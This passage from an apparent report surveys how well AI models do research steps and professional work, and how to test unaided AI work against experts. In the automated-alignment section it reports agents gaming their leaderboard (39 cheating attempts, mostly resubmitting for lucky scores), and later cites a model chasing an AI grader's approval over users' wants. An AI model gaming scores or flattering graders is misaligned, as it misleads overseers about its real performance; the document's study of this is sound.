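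Models may also be able to explain a proof well enough for readers to use its idea. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude to help with the writing and figures, and OpenAI's models write proofs in ordinary language as well as in Lean. A fair test would give some specialists a model's explanation of a proof and others a mathematician's explanation of the same proof, without telling them which they had, and then compare how well each group could apply the idea to a new problem.

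## Research that no proof checker can settle

A proof checker such as Lean can't verify a finding in biology. Most research involves choosing a question, designing a study that could answer it, carrying out the study and judging what the result means. AI systems are much better at some of these steps than at others, and people often cite a test of one step as evidence about all four.

### Carrying out a calculation

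In theoretical physics, which is close to mathematics, models already carry out calculations about as well as specialists. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked experts for unpublished problems from current research, with answers that were easy to check but hard to guess. They collected 50 and did not exclude problems that AI systems could solve. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and physicists in neighbouring specialties considerably longer.

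One problem asks for the Page time, a turning point in how information escapes from a black hole, in a particular four-dimensional spacetime. An earlier paper had studied a similar setup in five dimensions. A solver has to recognise the connection from a terse question, rewrite the equations for four dimensions and solve them numerically, correctly handling the points where they break down. One of the earlier paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem.

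GPT-6 Astra, working in the Codex scaffold with web access, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 27. Without web access GPT-6 Astra still solved 46, so it must have memorised much of the literature. The team at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answers matched the corrected ones.

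Each agent had only one run, and a true success rate as low as 89% could produce a score of 49 out of 50. Some experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so a few answers may have leaked. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that a correct number doesn't guarantee a sound derivation. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), the strongest models correctly answered over 95% of 75 quantum field theory problems. But models sometimes reached a correct answer through reasoning that didn't support it, so a physicist who wants to build on a derivation would still have to read it.

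Giving the problems clear answers meant doing much of the research before the agents started. A physicist had already found a question and turned it into a calculation with one result, which Chandra and colleagues describe as a late stage of research. For some problems, they also supplied values for the symbols so that a program could check a number instead of comparing formulas. In their experience, current agents are poor at an earlier skill, dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding a simpler one that is just as interesting. They acknowledge that they can't quantify this and that other physicists may have seen something different.

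### A score to climb

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, sent it to a separate program for scoring and posted the result on a shared leaderboard. Unlike the agent in a physics problem, these agents saw their score after every attempt.

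For each safety benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a model from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents' total score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed half the gap on three of them and none on a fourth scored zero. The team also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. When they optimised the full score, their top methods for all ten failures beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

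For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw a score, so they couldn't revise, whereas each reported AI method was the best of roughly 150. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and the typical measurement error were two points, the highest-scoring method would appear about five points better than it was.

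Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. The agents apparently didn't need an experienced researcher's starting idea for work with a fast, well-built score, but people still had to decide which failures mattered and how to measure them.

An agent can also game a score. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance.

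### Experiments in a laboratory

Biology results can be checked too, but checking is slower, and someone has to make the molecule first. On 24 November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could use reasoning and code to design new proteins, a task usually done by specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to each of five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarises a report in Nature.

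A laboratory can discard designs that don't work, just as failed proofs can be discarded. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, testing 20 would give a 90% chance that at least one binds. But binding is an early requirement for a useful protein, and a drug must also be safe and do something helpful once it has bound. Specialised models also contributed to OpenAI's result by helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. To find out what GPT-6.2 added, an experimenter would have to run the same process without it.

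A second case in biology concerns discovery rather than design. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

In CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team cannot access them, according to The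 New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If Mestre is right about the overlap, at least one researcher who studied such enzymes already knew of the system, although it was new to the published literature. A search of every journal would not have revealed this. The overlap also does not show that anything leaked, because two teams searching similar DNA data can find the same system independently.

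Independence is even harder to establish. Anthropic's statements, if accurate, rule out two ways the Copenhagen work could have reached the search, but they don't address Mestre's explanation. A person can steer a search like this by choosing the database, describing what an interesting enzyme would look like, or picking one candidate from a long list. Any of these could be the main insight, and each would count as an intervention if it came after the agents started. Outsiders would need the complete instructions and the rejected candidates to judge how much the agents did. The disputed proof about fluid flow raised the same problem.

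### Designing the study

Researchers count study design as part of "taste", along with choosing problems and interpreting results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure it separately from programming. They set eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on. A fixed coding agent did all the programming, and the system under test could only describe experiments and read the reports. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

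The 24 human experts worked under the same rules, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt became the baseline. The main measure is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needs

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so a result that took the expert 40 hours would take the model about 17. Running the model cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts did. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the expert have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

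This is strong evidence that models can choose informative experiments and learn from them when every experiment returns a number. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the problems to be easy to verify, with quick feedback, so a model that draws a wrong conclusion soon gets a poor score and can reconsider. In Epoch AI's trial, GPT-6 Astra got no such feedback when it mistook the effect of its own faulty settings for a finding.

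Political science has no such score. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of American politics. PhD candidates and AI judges compared each proposal with a condensed paper by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which was which. Among other things, they judged which design would answer its own research question more convincingly. GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's. Older models proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, while newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule creates comparable groups.

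The comparison somewhat favours the models. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and they describe completed studies, whereas a proposal can depend on records that turn out to be missing or a rule that officials ignored. But this advantage doesn't easily explain the jump between older and newer models, since all of them had it.

The graders also judged which proposal would teach them more about an important question. The models, including the newest, mostly lost this comparison. But the human graders did not agree consistently about the quality of questions, and Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality is a meaningful quantity in their field.

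### Choosing what to work on

Anthropic's test of this skill shows how much effort it takes to get experts to agree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first, when two researchers compared two proposals for the same prompt, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about. On those pairs, researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed an estimated 77% of the time.

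The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Most others were close to 50%, although some of them lead on tests of agents. A model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% in about 95% of such tests, so even Fable 5's score is at the edge of that range. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Her report, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, found two near chance and one below it.

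Part of the shortfall comes from the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, the model agreed with the researchers on only about four of the 18, far fewer than guessing would give. Baig and colleagues found that on these pairs models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the prompt more directly, although the instructions had asked judges not to. When the team removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

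In the online discussion of *TASTE*, readers fairly objected that the human labels came after a conversation, while each model judged alone. One of the benchmark's developers replied that it might be more precise to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The results don't show that a lone researcher is no better than a model, because the 53% includes many close calls that the final test leaves out. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models had no web search.

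A bigger limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals. TASTE measures agreement with experienced researchers, who may be wrong about which project would have succeeded. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This comparison has its own bias, because a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count as a miss.

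One of two further tests of judgement in METR's November update was the evaluation-design task, where no model produced anything that METR's staff found useful. Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if the bar marks a competent design rather than one METR would use. The rating suggests real progress over the year, but the models' designs have not yet saved anyone any work.

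In the other task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, who worked on the update with Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

### Do checkable answers explain the gap?

A common explanation for this pattern is the way companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward if it succeeds and becomes more likely to repeat whatever worked. If a program can mark the attempts, the model can practise an enormous number of times. Choosing a research question is harder to practise this way because no program can check within minutes whether the question is fruitful.

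Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support. The three measures on which it found faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no similar speed-up on a test without outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on, but the data were too sparse to rule one out.

The studies of research give a further test of the explanation.

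| Work | Step | What decided success | Best AI compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics calculations | Carrying out | A known number | About equal |
| Alignment failures | Designing and carrying out | Benchmark scores | Ahead, but the experts had one try |
| TasteVal problems | Designing and judging results | A test score | Ahead |
| Political science designs | Designing | Graders' opinions | Ahead of published papers |
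| Political science questions | Choosing | Graders' opinions | Behind |
| AI safety proposals | Choosing | Researchers' preferences | Behind |
| New AI evaluations | Designing | METR staff's opinions | None considered useful |

The rows with an automatic score fit well. The political science designs don't, because the models overtook a leading scholar's papers even though no program can mark a study design. One possible reason is that social scientists have explained at length what makes a causal study convincing, and a model can learn those standards from textbooks without being rewarded for applying them. Explicit standards may therefore matter as well as automatic checks.

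A way to check the work is also not enough by itself. OpenAI's agents usually failed at writing code to serve finished models, even though engineers can test such code by running it.

We also can't tell from the table whether models are bad at choosing questions or bad at any task without a clear answer, because nearly all the tests of carrying out research have clear answers and all the tests of choosing questions depend on opinion. And disagreement among the graders makes a good model look worse than it is. On TASTE, the researchers themselves score only 77%, which is 27 percentage points above guessing.

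A better experiment would let a model choose among research questions whose value someone had already measured and kept secret. If models chose well there but badly on TASTE, the lack of a score would be the likelier explanation for the difference.

### Will judgement catch up?

On the optimistic view, models can be trained to judge research. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model on 700,000 pairs of papers, each made up of a highly cited paper and a less cited one from the same field and period. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) has AI judges look at later evidence about two proposals and vote on which was better, then uses the verdicts to teach a model that sees only the proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals with peer reviewers' soundness scores, over ten times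 as many items as TASTE has pairs.

Recent trends support the same conclusion. Within a few years, models went from losing to winning on political science designs, and their compute multiplier on TasteVal is growing quickly. Fable 5's score on TASTE rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, although no other model consistently benefited.

The first argument for pessimism is that these signals are unreliable. Citations measure attention, which fashionable but unimportant topics can also attract. Reviewers and AI judges can be fooled, and a model trained on their approval may learn to produce work that looks right but isn't. Mowshowitz (2026) already complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted.

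*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system's safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident that a new model was safe when it wasn't. More research of the same kind wouldn't help, because it could repeat the same errors.

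Time is another obstacle. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train. An agent can make far fewer attempts when a failure appears only after days of work, and the value of a research question may not be clear for years. It is also uncertain whether skill at quickly scored tasks carries over to slower ones. In the discussion of TASTE, its developer argued that if practice on one hard-to-check benchmark transferred easily to others, models would probably be much stronger already.

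Models' judgement will probably improve first in fields where results arrive within hours or days, as they do in much of AI research. That could speed up AI development considerably without making models better at choosing research questions in political science, where even the experts who graded the proposals could not agree on what made a good one.

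## What happens when people check and steer the AI

Most people who use AI at work set its tasks, correct its output and decide when the result is finished. Comparing their results with those of the same AI working alone is another way to measure what the AI lacks. Suppose a tax adviser and an agent together get 90 letters in 100 right, while the agent alone gets 75. The adviser is supplying something the agent doesn't have, such as the August deadline in Anna's letter. If the agent does as well or better without her, the case for unaided work is stronger, provided she is qualified and has enough time to check properly.

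A full comparison scores the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many studies report only that people do better with AI than without it, which can't show whether people improve on what the AI does alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) argues that an organisation should keep people and AI working together only if they do better together than either does alone. In all six clinical settings the paper reanalysed, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the model alone. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, people and AI together did better than either alone.

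A company usually sees only the joint result, so it would have to repeat some tasks with the person alone and others with the agent alone. Khosravi and Huo prove that the best number of repeats falls with the square root of the cost of each one. If a repeat by an expert costs 100 times as much as one by the agent, and nothing else differs, the expert should do a tenth as many.

### When the pair does worse than the AI

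The largest collection of such experiments agrees with the clinical results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combine 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70% of those working alone. Only 171 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the person and AI together scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of them did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

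The better performer was sometimes the person, so this average doesn't show how often people made the AI's work worse. The same researchers' 2024 review, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, separated the two cases. Margondai and colleagues report that the pair beat the person by 0.46 when the person was stronger, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

This pattern can result from simple arithmetic, because a checker corrects some of the AI's errors but also changes some of its right answers to wrong ones. Suppose she corrects 30% of the errors and makes 5% of the right answers wrong, however good the AI is.

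| AI alone | Gain from repaired errors | Loss from spoiled answers | AI with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 points | 3 points | 69% |
| 80% | 6 points | 4 points | 82% |
| 90% | 3 points | 4.5 points | 88.5% |

This checker raises accuracy when the AI is right less than about 86% of the time and lowers it when the AI is right more often. A better AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that a checker could wrongly change, so checkers have to become more careful as the AI improves.

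The evidence is less conclusive than the number of papers suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, which tends to leave out the newest models, and the results varied greatly between experiments. Choosing the better performer after seeing the scores is also slightly unfair to the pair. If the person and the AI were equally good and each average came from 50 attempts, luck alone would put the higher average about 0.08 above their true level, which is much less than 0.35.

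Human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these experiments may also have differed in other ways. Their own review also divided the work. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages. They call this a sanity check and say larger independent audits are needed.

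### Experts in a crowded workspace

Experts added a good deal in a May 2026 test of office work, *Workspace-Bench 1.0*. Tang, Zhou and colleagues built the digital workspaces of five employees, including a logistics manager and a researcher, with 20,476 files in total. The 388 tasks require an agent to find the relevant files and work out how they are connected, for example by identifying the latest version of a document. Each task has a rubric of about 19 criteria.

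Twenty experts using agents met 80.7% of the criteria. The best combination of model and scaffold, GLM-5.1 in DeepAgent, met nearly 60% by itself, and the average combination met 43.3%. On a typical task, the experts missed about four criteria and the best agent missed about eight. The experts plausibly helped most with knowing which of several similar files to trust, because people learn that kind of thing on the job.

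But the comparison has no score for experts working without agents, so it can't show whether the agents helped them. Some of the 21-point lead over the best agent could come from work the experts would have done just as well alone. The 80.7% is also a share of criteria, like Epoch AI's 65%, so a manager might still have sent back many of the deliverables. The comparison is also old for this field, since it predates GPT-6 Astra.

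*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer model from the same family, GLM 5.2, with professionals on 220 GDPval tasks. For each task, one expert produced a deliverable alone and another produced one using AI. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted experts' work only about half as often as it did the unaided experts' work. The assisted experts also took about 23% less time.

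This supports the earlier point that an expert with AI is the hardest comparison for a system to beat. It doesn't show how much the experts added, because the comparison doesn't include the AI they used working alone. An AI judge chose the winners, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 comparisons that both assessed. Zeinali and colleagues tested only models they could run on their own hardware, so they could measure energy use. The leading closed models might have done better against the assisted experts.

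### A complete notebook with a meaningless result

What a person adds also depends on whether she can recognise a bad result. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft study from October in which 20 professionals thought aloud while doing the same data-science task with the same AI agent. They were designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, so some knew the field well and others hardly at all. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The task came from a real hiring assessment, for which candidates had several days.

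The data did not record who had left, as noted in the instructions, so participants had to construct a substitute label. The agent usually did this in a circular way. It might, for example, label everyone with long hours and few meetings as likely to leave, then train a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. The model would only reproduce the agent's own rule, but its reported accuracy would be 90% or more.

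Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Fifteen of the 20 submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models had the circular fault. Experts more often divided the problem into parts, questioned the assumptions and corrected the agent. They finished less in the half hour but understood their work better. People who trusted the agent more were more confident in the result, though their work was no better.

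A non-expert can see that a notebook has code, charts and a high accuracy figure, but here the fault produced the high figure. A manager who picked the submission with the best accuracy could easily have picked an invalid one. In the break-even formula for checking, an unqualified checker raises the share of failures that get through. This situation is fairly common. Ma and colleagues cite an analysis in which 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use involved work outside the person's occupation.

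The study is too small to show how much expertise protects against such errors, and Ma and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses. The half-hour limit forced people to choose between finishing and checking; with several days, the experts might have done both. The agent also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A newer model might avoid the circular label without help, which would improve the non-experts' work without improving their ability to check it.

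### How much checking an agent needs

If checking takes experts, a company will want to use them only where needed. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Scale AI, measures how much human review an agent needs to reach a set level of reliability. In its example, the agent reads a patient's record and answers an audit question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also states its confidence. The hospital accepts the answer if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a clinician.

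Let c be the share of answers the hospital accepts without review, a the success rate on those answers and h the clinicians' success rate on the rest. Then

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Chatrath and colleagues used half of their 750 cases to find the threshold that required the least review, and the other half to test it. An agent qualifies only if the lower end of its confidence interval on the second half reaches the target. When choosing the threshold, they aimed five percentage points above the target to allow for chance.

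GPT-5.4 alone was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, so they would look nearly equal on a leaderboard. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review only 29.6%. At $50 a review, clinician review would cost $4,800 less per 1,000 cases with Sonnet 5.

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better predicted its errors. If the hospital had chosen cases for review at random, clinicians would have had to review nearly half of them with either model to reach 81%, the target plus the margin. By that rough calculation, choosing cases by the model's confidence saved about 8 reviews per 100 cases with GPT-5.4 and about 19 with Sonnet 5.

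These results assume that clinicians resolve 90% of the cases they receive. No clinicians took part in this step, and the cases an agent is unsure about may well be harder than average. If reviewers resolved only 70%, Sonnet 5's reliability with review would fall from about 81% to about 75%, below the target. The assumption also limits overall reliability to 90% unless the agent does better than the reviewers on the cases it keeps, which none of the 16 systems did.

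A target of 76% would still leave up to a quarter of the audits wrong, which is too many for most clinical purposes. Chatrath and colleagues leave each organisation to set its own target and don't claim that 76% is enough. An expert-competitive system would have to match the professional's success rate without review. These two models were about 17 points below the rate assumed for the clinicians.

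### Trials of speed

Other trials measure how much time AI saves people. METR's best-known one ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Ma and colleagues note that the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

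METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

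Holding back tasks from a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks and AI halves the time on four of them, a saving of 20% overall. If she withholds three of those four, the trial will measure a saving of only 7%. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

In November 2026, METR piloted a design that avoids some of these problems, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants each had eight hours of active human time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. This design meant that nobody had to work without AI or got to choose an easier task. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up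 of 1.8 times.

This is a large gain between models released only months apart, but it comes from a pilot on one task with an automatic score, the kind of work that suits AI best. If progress with Opus 4.6 had almost stopped by the eighth hour, even a slightly better script would count as hours saved. The speed-up also doesn't measure how much the people contributed. It could have been the same whether they supplied the main ideas or merely approved the model's suggestions. Finding out would require a comparison with Fable 5 working alone with no time limit.

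### What employers report

Workers' own estimates are higher than most of the trial results. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondents said AI made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts the gains are this large, partly because its own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. It suspects its staff were thinking of the gap between the time developers thought they saved and the time they actually saved.

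Company accounts show much less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than in the previous survey. The 37% includes companies with any effect, tiny or huge, so the share could stay flat while the companies already in it gained more.

Saved time is also slow to affect profit. If 100 employees each save an hour a week and an hour costs $100, the saved time is worth $10,000 a week. But the company's profit doesn't change unless it sells the extra hours or employs fewer people, and competitors with the same tools may force it to pass the savings on to customers. Any remaining gain has to cover the cost of the AI and of checking its work.

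A flat figure is therefore weak evidence that AI can't work unaided. A system could match good tax advisers for a year before many firms had tested it, settled who was liable for its mistakes and changed their staffing. A rising figure would be ambiguous too, because a firm can profit from an assistant that drafts letters quickly even if an adviser has to correct every one.

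## How to test whether the gap has closed

A direct test of unaided work would give an AI system and ordinary professionals the same ordinary work and judge both the same way. Earlier studies, such as the Remote Labor Index and Mercor's trial with accountants, do only part of this.

Pan and colleagues argue that any claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and documented evidence. Suppose a firm of tax advisers like Anna's wants to make such a claim about an AI agent. It could define a failure as a letter an expert would not send to the client without changes, and limit the claim to the firm's usual work for individuals. It would then need a trial to provide the evidence.

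### A trial at a tax firm

The firm draws tasks at random from client requests, because a partner choosing them might pick the tidy ones. An adviser and the agent each do every task separately. Only the adviser's letter goes to the client, so a mistake by the agent harms nobody. The agent gets everything the adviser gets, including the firm's notes from earlier years and the client's whole folder, with its outdated and irrelevant files.

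Both may ask the client questions through a coordinator, who passes on only facts. The coordinator will relay an answer to "When did you move out?" but not to "Should I also consider 2027?" An attempt counts as a failure if the coordinator gives a hint, or if the agent gives up and refers the case to a partner, though the firm should record referrals separately.

The advisers should have typical experience and work to normal deadlines, with their usual colleagues and tools, including any AI.

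Two experts from another firm then read each letter and its supporting calculations, without knowing who wrote it, and decide whether they would send it unchanged. A third expert settles disagreements. An AI judge would be cheaper, but it could be too generous, as the Center for AI Safety's was. All the letters use the same template so that the layout doesn't reveal which ones the agent wrote. The experts also guess who wrote each letter, and if they are right much more than half the time, the judging wasn't blind.

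The acceptance rate counts all rejected letters equally, so the experts should also estimate the harm each one would have caused. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on severity. The worst error therefore counts only four times as much as a minor one, which is too narrow a range for tax advice. If Anna lost the exclusion on a $250,000 gain and paid 15% tax on it, the missed deadline would cost her $37,500, while a wrong date at the top of the letter would waste a minute of someone's time.

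Counting the harm in dollars would be better than comparing acceptance rates. Suppose the experts reject ten of the advisers' 100 letters and ten of the agent's 100. If each of the advisers' rejected letters would have cost a client $500, the total harm is $5,000. If nine of the agent's would have cost $100 each and the tenth $37,500, the total is $38,400. The firm should therefore set a separate limit on severe errors before the trial starts.

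Only the agent's first attempt at each task counts toward its acceptance rate. The agent then repeats 100 randomly chosen tasks four more times to show how much its results vary. The firm also records the full cost of each accepted letter, counting the adviser's time and the partner's usual review for the adviser's letters, and computing, checking and repairs for the agent's.

### How many tasks the trial needs

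If an agent makes a severe error in a share f of tasks, the chance that it gets through n tasks without one is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f), or about 3 ÷ f

If the agent makes no severe errors in n tasks, the firm can be 95% confident that the agent's true rate of severe errors is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is under 1%, the agent must complete about 300 tasks without a severe error. Each severe error during the trial raises the number of tasks needed.

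| Severe errors in the trial | Tasks needed to show a rate under 5% | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

An agent that is good enough can still easily fail this test. If its true rate of severe errors were 0.5%, half the limit, it would complete 300 tasks without one only 22% of the time. Repeating the same tasks doesn't help much. Five clean runs on each of 60 tasks are weaker evidence than one clean run on each of 300, because the agent might always fail on a kind of request that didn't come up among the 60.

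The acceptance rate needs a different method, because the advisers sometimes fail too. An ordinary significance test looks for a difference between the two sides. But a very small trial will rarely find a significant difference, even between a good adviser and a bad one, so finding none doesn't show that the agent is as good. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the agent. The firm first chooses a margin, the largest shortfall it would tolerate. The agent passes only if every value in the 95% confidence interval for its shortfall is below that margin.

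Let a be the agent's true acceptance rate, h the advisers' and M the margin. The number of tasks for each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + h(1 − h)] ÷ M²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing an agent that really is as good as the advisers. If both acceptance rates are 90% and the margin is five percentage points, n is about 565. Halving the margin would quadruple n to about 2,260.

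With 565 tasks, the interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the measured difference. Suppose the experts accept 509 of the advisers' letters (90.1%) and 503 of the agent's (89.0%). The interval then runs from 4.6 points worse to 2.5 points better, and the agent passes. If they accept only 497 of the agent's letters (88.0%), the interval extends to 5.8 points worse, and the agent fails. Failing means only that the trial couldn't rule out the agent being unacceptably worse.

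The formula treats the two sets of results as independent, but here both sides do the same tasks. If they tend to fail on the same ones, the firm needs fewer tasks. If each side had 90% of its letters accepted and the results were independent, the experts would accept exactly one of the two letters on 18% of tasks. If they accept exactly one on only 10%, about 314 tasks are enough.

Careless grading makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Suppose 20% of the agent's letters and 10% of the advisers' are faulty, but the experts overlook half of all faulty letters. They will reject only 10% of the agent's letters and 5% of the advisers', so a ten-point gap will look like a five-point one. To check for this, the firm can include some letters with known faults, such as a missing deadline, and report how many the experts catch.

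A large firm or a professional body could afford a trial of this size. Two experts would each read 1,530 letters, including the 400 from repeated runs. At half an hour per letter and $100 an hour, their reading would cost $153,000. The agent's runs, at $10 each, would add about $10,000. The advisers' letters would cost nothing extra because clients already pay for them.

### The same method in breast cancer screening

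Medical researchers have already used a non-inferiority test on AI in routine work. MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

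The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This rate is a better measure than graders' opinions because it depends on what later happened to the women, but measuring it meant waiting two years.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The margin was 20%, so the top of the interval had to be below 1.20, and AI-supported screening passed narrowly. By a rough calculation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have made it fail.

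Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "Fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 under AI-supported screening and 93 without it. But the confidence interval for the ratio includes 1, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial does show that AI-supported screening led to no more than 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

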